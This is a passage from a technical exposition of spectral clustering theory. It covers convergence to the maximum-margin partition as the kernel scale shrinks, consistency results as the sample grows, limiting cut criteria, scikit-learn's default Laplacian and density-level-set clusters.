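**The best cut limits the eigenvalues.** The relaxed problem allows the indicator vectors of every partition and more besides, so its minimum, which is the sum $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k$ of the first $k$ eigenvalues, is at most the ratio cut of the maximum-margin partition. A group $C$ has $|C|(n-|C|)$ edges leaving it, each of weight at most $K(\Delta/\sigma)$, and the ratio cut divides their total by $|C|$. Adding up the $k$ groups gives

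$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k \le nk\,K(\Delta/\sigma) .$$

**Short edges pull a cluster together.** Applying the identity for $u^\top L u$ to all $k$ eigenvectors at once turns the same sum into a sum over pairs of items:

$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|U_i - U_j\|^2 .$$

No single pair can contribute more than the total. If items $i$ and $j$ are at most $r$ apart, their similarity is at least $K(r/\sigma)$, and so $\|U_i-U_j\|^2$ is at most $nk\,K(\Delta/\sigma)/K(r/\sigma)$. Any two items of a cluster are joined by a chain of fewer than $n$ such steps. By the triangle inequality, their rows are at most

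$$n^{3/2}k^{1/2}\sqrt{\frac{K(\Delta/\sigma)}{K(r/\sigma)}} = n^{3/2}k^{1/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2-r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

apart, where the right-hand side is for the Gaussian kernel. This tends to zero with σ whenever $\Delta > r$. To cover all permitted kernels at once, Hofmeyr replaces $\Delta^2-r^2$ with the smaller $\delta^2$, which gives away a good deal in the Gaussian case, since $\Delta^2 - r^2 = \delta(\Delta+r)$.

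**Orthogonality keeps the clusters apart.** Nothing so far rules out that all $n$ rows collapse onto a single point, which would make the eigenvectors useless. Suppose first that the contraction is perfect, so that all $n_l$ items of cluster $l$ share the row $w_l$. Since the columns of $U$ are orthonormal, so are the columns of the $k \times k$ matrix with rows $\sqrt{n_l}\,w_l$. A square matrix with orthonormal columns also has orthonormal rows. The vectors $w_l$ are therefore at right angles to each other and have length $1/\sqrt{n_l}$, and Pythagoras gives

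$$\|w_l - w_m\|^2 = \frac{1}{n_l}+\frac{1}{n_m} \ge \frac{2}{n} .$$

Hofmeyr's Proposition 5 extends this to rows that are nearly equal. If every row is within $\eta$ of its cluster's representative, and $\eta < 1/(3nk^2)$, then the representatives are at least $\sqrt{2/n} - \sqrt{12}\,k(3n\eta)^{1/4}$ apart. Combining this with the bound from the chains gives the theorem.

The last step depends on using exactly as many eigenvectors as clusters. With $k+1$ eigenvectors the matrix would no longer be square, and Hofmeyr shows that $k+1$ orthonormal columns cannot all be nearly constant on $k$ clusters. When several eigenvalues coincide, it doesn't matter which eigenvectors the computer returns, because replacing them with another orthonormal basis of the same space rotates all the rows together and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

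### What happens to the eigenvalue gap

The same bounds describe the eigenvalues themselves, and the result is awkward for anyone who hopes to read the number of clusters off them. Applied to $k+1$ clusters, the first step of the proof shows that $\lambda_{k+1}$ is at most $n(k+1)K(\ell_k/\sigma)$. Hofmeyr also bounds it from below by a multiple of $K(\ell_k/\sigma)$, up to a term that becomes negligible. So for a Gaussian kernel and a tree without ties,

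$$-\sigma^2 \ln \lambda_{k+1} \to \ell_k^2 \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0 .$$

In this limit, the eigenvalues encode the lengths of the tree's edges. They are all close to zero, and each is vastly larger than the one before it. At a very small σ, a large ratio between eigenvalues $k$ and $k+1$ is therefore no evidence that the data have $k$ clusters. The edge lengths give the same information and are easier to judge.

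### Self-edges

Hofmeyr proves the result for the unnormalised Laplacian and for the normalised Laplacian with and without self-edges. Self-edges don't affect the unnormalised Laplacian, but in the normalised case, whether the theorem holds under the same conditions depends on them.

With self-edges, every item has degree at least 1, so a group's volume is at least its number of members. Its normalised cut is therefore no larger than its ratio cut, and the first step of the proof still holds. The spectral coordinates are now the rows of $D^{-1/2}U$, and Theorem 14 gives nearly the same bounds for them as Theorem 12 does for $U$.

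The published lower bound on the distance between clusters has an error. The columns of $D^{-1/2}U$ are not orthonormal, so Hofmeyr's Corollary 6 rescales them, applies Proposition 5 and converts back. The conversion should multiply by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $U^\top D^{-1}U$, but the corollary divides by the square root of the largest. For example, if the data form two tight clumps of 500 items each, very far apart, then every item has degree 500 and the clumps end up 0.0028 apart in the new coordinates, but Theorem 14 puts them at least 0.045 apart once σ is small compared with the gap. The correct factor is at least $1/\sqrt n$, which lowers the guaranteed distance from about $\sqrt{2/n}$ to about $\sqrt2/n$. The convergence to the maximum-margin partition still holds, because the corrected bound is positive and does not depend on σ, while the clusters themselves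 contract to points.

Without self-edges, the degrees tend to zero with σ, at different rates for different items, and dividing by them can undo the advantage of a wide gap. The extreme case is a cluster with a single item, such as the outlier beside the two triangles. Its cut equals its volume, so its term in the normalised cut is exactly 1, however far away it is. Theorem 15 therefore requires every cluster to have at least two members. It also requires $\Delta^\alpha > 3r^\alpha$ for the kernel $\exp(-t^\alpha)$. For the Gaussian kernel, this means that the spacing $\Delta$ must exceed $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ times the connecting distance $r$.

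Part of that requirement comes from the faulty corollary. With the right conversion factor, the rest of the proof works whenever $\Delta^\alpha > 2r^\alpha$, or $\Delta > 1.41\,r$ in the Gaussian case. This threshold can't go lower. For example, in the set of points 0, 1, 2.3, 2.31, 3.31 and 3.32, the widest gap is the 1.3 between 1 and 2.3, and the connecting distance is 1. At σ = 0.3 and without self-edges, the normalised cut is 0.0004 for a split at the widest gap and 0.00005 for a split between 2.31 and 3.31. The first value is higher because the points 0 and 1 are so weakly tied to each other that even a very weak tie to the other points noticeably raises the normalised cut. The ratio between the two values grows as σ shrinks, so spectral clustering converges to the wrong partition without self-edges, but to the right one with them.

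Hofmeyr mentions two ways around the stricter condition. One is to raise $\alpha$ while lowering σ, which works because $(\Delta/r)^\alpha$ eventually exceeds 3 for any $\Delta > r$. For $\Delta/r = 1.3$, an $\alpha$ of 4.2 is enough. The other is to put a fixed lower limit on the degrees, which some authors already recommend to keep the eigenvalue computation stable.

### Nine points on a line

The following example is made up for illustration and does not come from Hofmeyr. Let the items be the numbers

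$$0,\; 1,\; 2,\; 3,\quad 5,\; 6,\; 7,\; 8,\quad 12 ,$$

with $k=2$. Most people would probably see two groups of four and a stray point. The longest tree edges are 4 (from 8 to 12) and 2 (from 3 to 5), so the maximum-margin partition isolates the 12, with $\delta = 2$. The table compares the normalised cut of that partition with the cost of splitting between 3 and 5.

| Items and graph | σ | Isolate the stray points | Split between 3 and 5 |
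|---|---|---|---|
| Nine points, self-edges | 1 | 0.00000012 | 0.0055 |
| Nine points, no self-edges | 1 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| The same with an extra point at 13, no self-edges | 1 | 0.00000018 | 0.014 |
| Nine points, self-edges | 5.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

With self-edges and σ = 1, isolating the 12 gives a normalized cut about 45,000 times lower. Its cut is $e^{-16}$, about 10⁻⁷, and this is divided by a volume of 1, which comes from the self-edge. Without self-edges, the volume equals the cut, so the normalized cut rises to 1. Spectral clustering then splits the data in the middle, and it continues to do so as σ shrinks.

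So removing self-edges protects against a single outlier, but not against two that are close together. If a second stray point appears at 13, its similarity to the first gives the pair a volume of 0.74, and the penalty for isolating them is again almost zero. Theorem 15 now applies, since both clusters have at least two members and the spacing of 4 is more than $\sqrt3$ times the connecting distance of 2. In a large data set, a few near-duplicates far from the other points would have the same effect.

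Choosing $k=3$ avoids the problem for these nine points. With self-edges and σ = 1, the first four eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are about 0, 10⁻⁷, 0.006 and 0.17. The first clear jump on a linear scale comes after the third eigenvalue. The maximum-margin partition for $k=3$ consists of the two groups of four and the stray point.

### What the standard software computes

Most researchers who run spectral clustering in Python use the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which relies on the numerical library SciPy. According to its documentation, SciPy's *laplacian* function replaces the diagonal of the similarity matrix with zeros when it normalises. In scikit-learn 1.7.2, *_spectral_embedding.py* calls this function with normalisation on by default, then divides the eigenvectors by the square roots of the degrees. So scikit-learn's default is the Laplacian without self-edges,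 which needs the stricter conditions of Theorem 15. A user can't restore the self-edges by supplying a similarity matrix with ones on the diagonal, because SciPy discards them.

After SciPy builds the Laplacian, scikit-learn sets every diagonal entry to 1. This changes only the entries for items with no edges, because the others are already 1. SciPy gives an item with no edges a row of zeros, so the item has its own eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Changing the diagonal entry raises that eigenvalue to 1, so it is no longer among the small eigenvalues that the clustering uses. This is consistent with the nine points, where a lone item never formed its own cluster.

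The default kernel in scikit-learn's *SpectralClustering* is $\exp(-\gamma\,d^2)$ with $\gamma = 1$, so $\sigma = 1/\sqrt\gamma = 1$ regardless of the data's units or number of dimensions. Approaching the small-$\sigma$ limit requires raising $\gamma$. The library also offers a graph that joins each item to its nearest neighbours. Hofmeyr's theorems do not cover that graph, because whether two items are joined depends on other nearby items as well as on the distance between them.

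### How small σ must be

Theorem 12 becomes informative when its lower bound on the distance between clusters turns positive. For the Gaussian kernel, working through the constants gives the condition

$$\sigma < \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{9\ln(nk) + 11.6}} .$$

With 1,000 items and two clusters, σ must be below $\delta/8.9$. For the normalised Laplacian with self-edges, the limit is $\delta/9.3$ (Theorem 14). Without self-edges, it is $\sqrt{\Delta^2-3r^2}/9.8$ (Theorem 15). These limits depend only mildly on size. For a million items and ten clusters, the first limit is $\delta/12.5$.

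These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. For the two rings, the formula requires σ below 0.20, but the second eigenvector already separates them at σ = 0.5, because the ratio cut between the rings is only about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while the smallest eigenvalue for variation along the outer ring is about 0.01. For the nine points, the formula gives 0.33, but the maximum-margin partition already had the lower cut value at σ = 1. Hofmeyr says the bounds are loose for most graphs because he wanted them to depend only on the two distances.

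In practice people choose a much larger σ. Favati, Lotti and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method*, suggest setting the scale to the longest edge of the minimum spanning tree. They write the kernel as $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, so their rule corresponds to $\sqrt2$ times that edge in the notation $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$. Two items on either side of the widest gap then have similarity 0.61, so they hardly count as separated. For the nine points the rule gives σ = 5.66, the last row of the table, where splitting in the middle has a slightly lower objective value than isolating the 12, even with self-edges. The theorem gives no reason to call a partition found with such a scale a maximum-margin partition, though it may still be a good one.

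Favati and colleagues warn against a very small σ because all similarities would be close to zero and all points would look equally far apart. This is a problem on a computer but not in exact arithmetic, because the proof relies on the ratios of similarities, which become more extreme as σ shrinks. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so adding a similarity below 10⁻¹⁶ to 1 has no effect. The Gaussian similarity drops below that level at a distance of about 6σ, and beyond about 27σ the computer stores it as exactly zero.

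At σ = δ/8.9, the similarity across the gap is at most $e^{-80}$, or about 10⁻³⁵, and the first $k$ eigenvalues are all zero as far as the computer can tell. That by itself does no damage, because any basis of the space they span gives the same distances between rows. But the computer must still be able to tell this space apart from the next eigenvector, and $\lambda_{k+1}$ is about the size of the similarity at distance $\ell_k$ or smaller. Roughly speaking, then, $\ell_k$ has to be less than 6σ while $\ell_{k-1}-\ell_k$ is more than 8.9σ. Both are possible only if the last deleted tree edge is about 2.5 times as long as the longest edge that remains. (Using $\Delta^2-r^2$ instead of $\delta^2$ for the Gaussian kernel reduces this to about 1.8.)

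The rings easily meet this condition, with a ratio of 3.8, but data without such a clear gap do not. Suppose the two longest tree edges among 1,000 items are 1.00 and 0.99. Even with the sharper Gaussian version of the bound, σ would have to be about 0.016. An edge of length 0.99 is then 63σ long, and its similarity is stored as exactly zero. The graph splits into many more than two pieces, and its eigenvectors no longer contain information about which gap was widest. Single linkage is a better way to compute the maximum-margin partition because it only has to compare 1.00 with 0.99.

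High-dimensional data can reach this point even when no one has chosen a small σ. Two vectors with 4,096 independent entries of variance 1 are typically about 90 apart. At scikit-learn's default of σ = 1, every similarity between such vectors is exactly zero, so the graph has no edges. Scikit-learn then warns that the graph is not fully connected but still computes eigenvectors, which are arbitrary in this case. Researchers should therefore compare typical distances with σ before interpreting clusters of activations.

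### Power spectral clustering

Another way to reach the same limit is to raise every Gaussian similarity to a power $p$ and let $p$ grow, since this has the same effect as dividing σ by $\sqrt p$. Challa, Danda and colleagues (2017), in *An introduction to gamma-convergence for spectral clustering*, studied the limit with gamma-convergence, a theory of how the minimisers of a family of optimisation problems change with a parameter. They calculated the gamma limit of spectral clustering and compared it with methods based on minimum spanning trees.

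*Power Spectral Clustering* (Challa and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into an algorithm that combines spectral clustering with clustering on the maximum spanning tree of the similarities, which is the minimum spanning tree of the distances. Under certain conditions its running time grows as $n \log n$, compared with $n^{3/2}$ for the traditional method. Challa and colleagues replaced the normalised cut in an existing image segmentation system with this algorithm and reported results similar to those of ordinary spectral clustering.

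Ties probably explain some of that similarity, which may seem surprising because Hofmeyr's limit is single linkage, with its chains and isolated points. Pixel values are whole numbers, so an image graph has many edges of equal weight. Wherever $\ell_{k-1} = \ell_k$, the order of the distances does not determine a partition and Hofmeyr's theorem does not apply, but a method that takes the limit of the eigenvector problem can still use the spectral criterion to choose among the tied cuts.

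## What the clusters converge to as the sample grows

Hofmeyr's theorem applies to a fixed set of items. Someone who clusters activations from ten thousand sentences usually hopes that another ten thousand from the same source would give similar clusters. To study this, statisticians treat the items as independent draws from a probability distribution and let their number $n$ grow. This is an idealisation for activations, because tokens from the same sentence are not independent. A method is *consistent* if its clusters converge to a fixed partition of the whole space that depends only on the distribution.

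Spectral clustering is consistent under fairly general conditions, meaning that its clusters converge to a limiting partition as the sample grows. This limit is usually not the maximum-margin partition, and it exists even for distributions that have no clusters.

### A fixed kernel scale

von Luxburg, Belkin and Bousquet (2008), in *Consistency of Spectral Clustering*, kept σ fixed while $n$ grew. An eigenvector has one entry per item, so eigenvectors for different samples have different lengths and can't converge in the ordinary sense. They therefore extended each eigenvector to a function on the whole space. Let $k(x,y)$ be the similarity, $P$ the distribution, and $d(x) = \int k(x,y)\,dP(y)$ the average similarity between $x$ and a random item. The normalised Laplacian then approaches the operator

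$$(U'f)(x) = f(x) - \int \frac{k(x,y)}{\sqrt{d(x)\,d(y)}}\, f(y)\,dP(y) .$$

The theorem assumes that the data space is compact (for vectors, closed and bounded) and that the similarity is continuous, symmetric and always above some positive constant $l$. Take an eigenvalue $\lambda \neq 1$ of $U'$ that has a single eigenfunction $f$, up to scaling. With probability one, and up to a change of sign, the matching eigenvector $v$ of the sample satisfies

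$$\max_i |v_i - f(x_i)| \to 0 .$$

If we split the items by whether $v_i$ exceeds a threshold, the resulting clusters converge too. When several eigenfunctions share an eigenvalue, only the space they span converges.

For the Gaussian kernel, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions. But the bound in the proof also contains a factor of at least $1/l^3$, so the rate alone doesn't show how large $n$ has to be for the error to be small. If the data space is $4\sigma$ across, $l$ is $e^{-16}$ and the factor is about $10^{21}$.

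The limit also depends on σ. Hofmeyr points out that a fixed kernel in effect blurs the distribution, so the limit is a property of the blurred version. Self-edges matter a lot when σ is tiny, but with a fixed kernel they make no difference in the limit, because each item's degree grows in proportion to $n$ and the self-edge adds only 1.

### How the unnormalised version fails

For the unnormalised Laplacian, von Luxburg and colleagues needed the stronger condition that $\lambda$ lies outside the range of $d$. If the space is connected, this range is the interval from the smallest average similarity to the largest.

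A simple calculation shows where the two conditions come from. The eigenvectors of $L$ make $u^\top L u / u^\top u$ small. For a vector that is 1 at item $i$ and 0 everywhere else, this ratio is the total weight of the edges from $i$ to other items, or about $n\,d(x_i)$. If item $i$ is poorly connected, the ratio can be small enough that an eigenvector singles out that item instead of separating real groups. In the normalised problem, the corresponding ratio for a single item is about 1, as it was for the lone outliers without self-edges, so eigenvectors with eigenvalues well below 1 avoid this problem.

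Von Luxburg and colleagues constructed an example where the second eigenvector fails to separate the clusters. The data space is the interval from 1 to 2, the density has two clear bumps, and the similarity is $k(x,y) = xy$. The degree function is then $d(x) = 1.5x$, and the only eigenvalue outside its range is the trivial 0. As the sample grows, the second eigenvector approaches a spike at the point with the lowest degree.

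This similarity is artificial, since it isn't higher for points that are closer together. But the same problem appeared with a Gaussian kernel and 200 points from four well-separated bell curves. At σ = 1, the eigenvectors with eigenvalues safely below the degree range separated the curves correctly. At larger σ, more of the eigenvalues moved towards that range, and eigenvectors with eigenvalues near or inside it were spikes on single points. The eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian remained informative even at σ = 50. Anyone who uses the unnormalised version should check that the relevant eigenvalues of $L$ are well below the smallest degree in the graph, and discard the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are not.

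The unnormalised operator converges, and *Identifiability and Consistent Recovery for the Unnormalized Graph Laplace Operators* (2026) proves a version of this for curved spaces. But the operator's eigenvectors need not converge.

### A shrinking kernel scale

A fixed σ never resolves details much smaller than σ. García Trillos and Slepčev (2015), in *A Variational Approach to the Consistency of Spectral Clustering*, let σ shrink as the sample grows, and worked out how fast it may do so. They assume that the items come from a bounded, connected region of $d$-dimensional space with $d \ge 2$, and that the density $\rho$ is continuous and stays between two positive constants. The scale must tend to zero, but more slowly than

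$$\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/d} \quad (d \ge 3), \qquad \frac{(\ln n)^{3/4}}{n^{1/2}} \quad (d = 2).$$

For $d \ge 3$ this condition is nearly the best possible. If the kernel joins only items within distance σ of each other and σ shrinks faster than this rate, the graph splits into disconnected pieces and no longer reflects the overall shape of the distribution.

The condition is mild when $d$ is small but becomes severe as $d$ grows. With a million items, $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$ is 0.024 for $d = 3$, 0.33 for $d = 10$ and 0.80 for $d = 50$. At $d = 50$, σ can hardly be smaller than the region.

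To see what the limit looks like, apply the identity for $u^\top L u$ to a smooth function $u$. Only pairs about σ apart contribute much, and for them $u_i - u_j$ is roughly the slope of $u$ times the distance. The number of such pairs near a point $x$ is proportional to $\rho(x)^2$, with one factor of $\rho$ for each end of the edge. After rescaling, $u^\top L u$ therefore tends to a multiple of $\int |\nabla u|^2 \rho^2\,dx$, and the eigenfunctions make the following ratios small:

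$$\text{unnormalised: } \frac{\int |\nabla u|^2 \rho^2\,dx}{\int u^2 \rho\,dx}, \qquad \text{normalised: } \frac{\int |\nabla u|^2 \rho^2\,dx}{\int u^2 \rho^2\,dx} .$$

Equivalently, they are eigenfunctions of the weighted Laplacians

$$-\frac1\rho\,\mathrm{div}(\rho^2 \nabla u) \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac1{\rho^2}\,\mathrm{div}(\rho^2\nabla u) ,$$

with zero slope across the edge of the region. (The symmetric matrix $D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$ has the same eigenvalues as the second operator, and its eigenvectors differ by a factor of $\sqrt\rho$.) A function can change cheaply where $\rho$ is low, so the eigenfunctions tend to be flat in dense regions and to change in sparse ones.

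García Trillos and Slepčev used gamma-convergence, the same theory that Challa and colleagues applied to power spectral clustering, to prove that the eigenvectors converge to these eigenfunctions. They also proved that the clusters from the final k-means step converge to those that k-means would find from the eigenfunctions. (If k-means has several equally good solutions in the limit, the clusters may alternate between them.)

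In this setting the unnormalised version no longer fails. Relative to the degrees, the informative eigenvalues shrink like $\sigma^2$, so they end up far below the cut value for separating one item from the rest. This assumes that the density stays above a positive constant, which is not true of a distribution with tails, such as a bell curve.

### How fast the eigenvectors converge

Later work has made these results much more precise. In *Minimax Rates for the Estimation of Eigenpairs of Weighted Laplace-Beltrami Operators*, García Trillos, Li and Venkatraman (2025) considered items on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a higher-dimensional space. They proved that no method can estimate an eigenvalue and its eigenfunction with a worst-case error that shrinks faster than $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. Under slightly stronger smoothness assumptions, graph Laplacians achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors.

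So spectral clustering wastes little of the information in a sample, but it converges slowly. Halving the error takes $2^{(d+4)/2}$ times as many items, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface. That is 8 times as many for $d = 2$, 128 times for $d = 10$ and 134 million times for $d = 50$. Activations with thousands of entries might still be manageable if they lie near a surface of low dimension. The rate for fixed σ is faster, at $1/\sqrt n$, because the blurred limit is easier to estimate.

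The items may also lie slightly off the surface. *Spectral Stability and Convergence of the Unnormalized Graph Laplacian* (2026) covers displacements up to $\tau$ and bounds the eigenvalue error by a multiple of $\sigma + \tau/\sigma$. This bound is lowest at $\sigma = \sqrt\tau$ and rises for smaller $\sigma$, so shrinking $\sigma$ further may not help even with unlimited data. If the items lie on several surfaces, *Minimax Rates and Improved Spectral Convergence for Multi-Manifold Clustering* (2026) shows that the surface of the highest dimension limits the overall rate. That result requires a graph that uses angles as well as distances to suppress edges between different surfaces.

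Other recent papers study the error. *First-order asymptotic expansions for spectral convergence of normalized graph Laplacians* (2026) splits the error into a random part, due to sampling, and a systematic part, due to σ being nonzero. *Central limit theorems for the eigenvalues of graph Laplacians on data clouds* (2025) describes how the eigenvalues fluctuate from sample to sample.

### Where the limiting cut goes

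The cut criteria also converge as the sample grows, and their limits are easier to interpret than eigenfunctions. In *On the Relation Between Low Density Separation, Spectral Clustering and Graph Cuts*, Narayanan, Belkin and Niyogi fixed a smooth boundary $S$, divided each similarity between items on opposite sides by the square root of the product of the two items' degrees, and added up the results. With suitable scaling, this total tends to $\int_S \rho(s)\,ds$, the size of the boundary weighted by the density along it.

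A low value can therefore come from a sparse region or from a short boundary. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of two dense round clusters joined by a thin, equally dense thread. Cutting the thread is sensible because it is much narrower than the clusters. The maximum-margin partition could never make that cut because the thread has no gap.

The integral alone doesn't penalise unbalanced partitions. Hofmeyr (2017), in *Improving Spectral Clustering using the Asymptotic Value of the Normalised Cut*, derived the limit of the full criterion. If $S$ divides the space into $S_1$ and $S_2$, and the kernel is $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/\sigma^2)$, then

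$$\frac{2\sqrt\pi}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{Ncut} \;\to\; \int_S \rho^2\,ds \left( \frac{1}{\int_{S_1}\rho^2\,dx} + \frac{1}{\int_{S_2}\rho^2\,dx} \right) .$$

Ratio cut has the probabilities of $S_1$ and $S_2$ in the denominators instead of the two integrals. The integrals use the squared density, so a group with a dense core counts as large even if it contains only a modest share of the items.

A balanced cut can be better than a cut through a region of low density. Suppose the density on $[0,1]$ is constant except for a very narrow dip at 0.1, where it is $\rho$ times the density elsewhere. Cutting at ½ gives a value of $2 + 2 = 4$, and cutting at the dip gives $\rho^2(1/0.1 + 1/0.9) = 11.1\rho^2$. The dip is the better place to cut only if its density is less than 60% of the density elsewhere.

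These limits hold for a boundary chosen in advance. Narayanan and colleagues left open whether the convergence is uniform over all boundaries, which would be one way to show that the *best* boundary converges. In addition, spectral clustering solves the relaxed problem, whose answer can differ from the best normalised cut. In the example with the dip, a function that changes sign inside a very narrow dip needs a very steep slope there, so the eigenfunction still changes sign near ½ even when the dip is deep enough that the best normalised cut falls inside it.

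Hofmeyr used the theorem to propose a rule for choosing σ, in which σ starts from the typical spread of the data and shrinks like $n^{-1/(2d+3)}$. On nine benchmark data sets, an algorithm with this rule reached an average score of 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement with the known classes. Three other spectral methods scored between 0.43 and 0.50, and k-means scored 0.66. The algorithm also chooses the number of clusters in its own way and merges outliers into their nearest cluster, so its score is not due to the rule for σ alone. In high dimensions, the rule hardly shrinks σ. For one of the data sets, 5,620 handwritten digits with 64 values each, the factor is 0.94, which leaves σ far above the small scales at which Hofmeyr's maximum-margin theorem applies.

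### How normalisation and the graph change the limit

The tails of a distribution show how much the choice between ratio cut and normalised cut matters. For example, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 could be cut at the mean or at 3, which would isolate only the upper tail.

| Limiting criterion | Cut at 0 | Cut at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cut | 0.64 | 0.015 |
| Normalised cut | 2.26 | 6.30 |

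Minimising ratio cut isolates the tail, because its value keeps falling towards zero as the cut moves further out. Minimising normalised cut splits the curve in half, even though there is only one cluster. But Hofmeyr shows that normalised cut also favours isolating a few outlying points if the integral of $\rho^2$ over a sphere of radius $b$ becomes negligible, as $b$ grows, compared with the integral over everything outside the sphere. Densities that decay like a power of distance have this property.

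Hoffmann, Hosseini and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral analysis of weighted Laplacians arising in data clustering*, studied two dense clusters in a bounded region where the density everywhere else is of order ε, with ε small. For both the normalised and unnormalised Laplacians, the second eigenvalue is of order $\varepsilon^2$ and its eigenfunction separates the clusters. They proved that the third eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian stays away from zero, so there is a clear jump after the second. Their numerical experiments suggest that the third eigenvalue of the unnormalised Laplacian is of order ε.

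The ratios given earlier make this plausible. For a function that varies only in the sparse region, the numerator is of order $\varepsilon^2$ in both versions. The unnormalised denominator is of order $\varepsilon$, so the ratio is also of order $\varepsilon$. The normalised denominator is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so the ratio is of constant order. Some small eigenvalues of the unnormalised Laplacian may therefore reflect only the nearly empty space around the clusters.

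Replacing the kernel with a nearest-neighbour graph changes the limit again. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results in which the weight $\rho^2$ in the numerator becomes $\rho^{1-2/d}$, so density matters much less, and in two dimensions the exponent is zero. *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction* (2011) compares a nearest-neighbour graph with one that joins all points within a fixed radius in an experiment on two-dimensional data. For each type of graph, the clusters were almost identical from sample to sample, with differences on the order of 0.001, and close to the cut that theory predicted. But the two types of graph cut the same distribution in different places, so one could not tell from their stability which cut was right.

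### Evenly spread points

The uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ is the clearest example of data without clusters for which spectral clustering still gives a stable answer. The theorem of von Luxburg and colleagues applies to every fixed σ, and because the distribution is symmetric, the second eigenfunction changes sign at ½. As σ shrinks, the limiting problem is $-u'' = \lambda u$ with zero slope at both ends. Its solutions are $\cos(j\pi x)$ with eigenvalues $j^2\pi^2$, and the solution for $j=1$ also changes sign at ½. The six vertices in a row were a small version of this, and the entries of their second eigenvector were six evenly spaced values of the same cosine.

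As the sample grows, spectral clustering with $k=2$ converges to the partition into $[0, ½]$ and $[½, 1]$. The estimate is consistent, even though nothing in the distribution changes at ½. The eigenvalues are a warning sign, because they rise in the proportions 0, 1, 4, 9, with no group of small ones followed by a jump. The same thing happens in two dimensions, where the theorem of García Trillos and Slepčev applies directly. On a rectangle with sides 2 and 1, the limiting cut runs across the middle of the long side.

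Now take the limits in the other order. Fix a sample of $n$ uniform points and let σ shrink to zero, so that spectral clustering cuts at the largest gap. Each gap is roughly exponentially distributed with mean $1/n$, so the expected number of gaps wider than $t$ is about $n e^{-nt}$. This equals 1 at

$$t = \frac{\ln n}{n} ,$$

which is the typical width of the largest gap. For 1,000 points it is 0.0069, about seven times the average gap. Every gap between neighbouring points is equally likely to be the largest, so the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval. In one sample out of five, the smaller cluster has less than a tenth of the points. A larger sample doesn't help, because the largest gap becomes narrower but its position is just as random.

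The two results require very different values of the scale σ. For 1,000 uniform points, the largest gap between neighbouring points exceeds the second largest by about 0.001 on average. With that difference, Hofmeyr's bound for the unnormalised Laplacian guarantees the maximum-margin partition when σ is below about 0.0001, whereas the growing-sample limit requires σ to be much larger than 0.0069.

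This conflict is general. A graph that joins all items within distance σ of each other is connected exactly when σ is at least $\ell_1$, the length of the longest edge in the minimum spanning tree. The growing-sample theorem requires σ to be much larger than $\ell_1$, while Hofmeyr's bounds require it to be several times smaller than $\ell_{k-1} - \ell_k$, which is less than $\ell_1$. No σ satisfies both conditions, so a researcher can't cite both theorems for the same clustering.

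Agreement between samples is therefore weak evidence for clusters. If activations from two separate batches of text give the same partition, the batches were large enough for the method to converge. Large samples of points spread evenly over an interval would also give matching partitions, even though such points have no clusters.

### Samples from a Gaussian mixture

The maximum-margin partition may do better when the distribution has two groups. Suppose half the items come from a bell curve with mean 0 and half from one with mean 6, both with standard deviation 1. In a sample of 100, the gap between the two groups is typically about 1.5, and the gap between the outermost point and its neighbour is about 0.4, so the maximum-margin partition for $k=2$ will usually separate the groups.

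With a million points, the sparse region between the groups contains thousands of them, and the largest gap there is only about 0.0016. The gap next to the outermost point is still about 0.2, because the distance between the most extreme values shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The maximum-margin partition now isolates a single tail point, and more data makes this outcome more certain. Hofmeyr observes the same for Gaussian mixtures in general, without a proof, and attributes it to the density being higher between the components than far out in the tails. The limiting normalised cut, by contrast, separates the groups at 3, where its value is about 0.0006.

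The maximum-margin partition agrees with the growing-sample limit if the distribution consists of $k$ separate pieces with empty space between them and no thinly populated parts. As the sample grows, the gaps inside each piece close up while those between the pieces stay open. The two can differ if the space between the pieces is sparse rather than empty, as in the example of Hoffmann and colleagues, where the density around the two dense clusters is of order ε. The normalised Laplacian still separates these clusters, but in a large sample the widest gaps are around stray points in the sparse region. Hofmeyr concludes that the maximum-margin partition is unlikely to be relevant to such data unless one removes the sparse points first.

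## Clusters as connected dense regions after sparse points are removed

The maximum-margin partition and the growing-sample limit can agree if a researcher first removes the items in sparse regions. The remaining items may then form groups separated by empty space, and the widest gaps lie between the same groups at every large sample size. Hofmeyr proved a theorem based on this idea.

The theorem uses a definition of a cluster that the statistician John Hartigan proposed in 1975. Let $p$ be the probability density of the items. The *level set* at height $\lambda$ is

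$$L(\lambda) = \{x : p(x) \ge \lambda\} ,$$

and a cluster is a connected component of it. Two places belong to the same cluster if some path between them never enters a region with density below $\lambda$.

The earlier mixture of two bell curves with means 0 and 6 has a density of 0.20 at the peaks and 0.0044 halfway between them. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the level set consists of two intervals, from −1.66 to 1.66 and from 4.34 to 7.66, which together hold 90% of the probability. The gap of 2.67 between them does not shrink as the sample grows. With a million points, the widest gap inside either interval is at most about 0.0003, so the maximum-margin partition of the remaining points separates the two curves. Before the sparse points were removed, it isolated a single tail point.

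### The procedure

The researcher doesn't know $p$, but can estimate it from the similarities that spectral clustering uses anyway:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{c_K}{n\sigma^d} \sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{\|x - x_i\|}{\sigma}\right) ,$$

where $c_K$ is a constant that makes the estimate integrate to one. At an item $x_j$, the sum is the item's degree in the graph with self-edges. Removing the items in sparse regions therefore means removing the vertices with low degree. The whole procedure is as follows.

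1. Compute the similarities at scale σ and the estimate $\hat p$ at every item.
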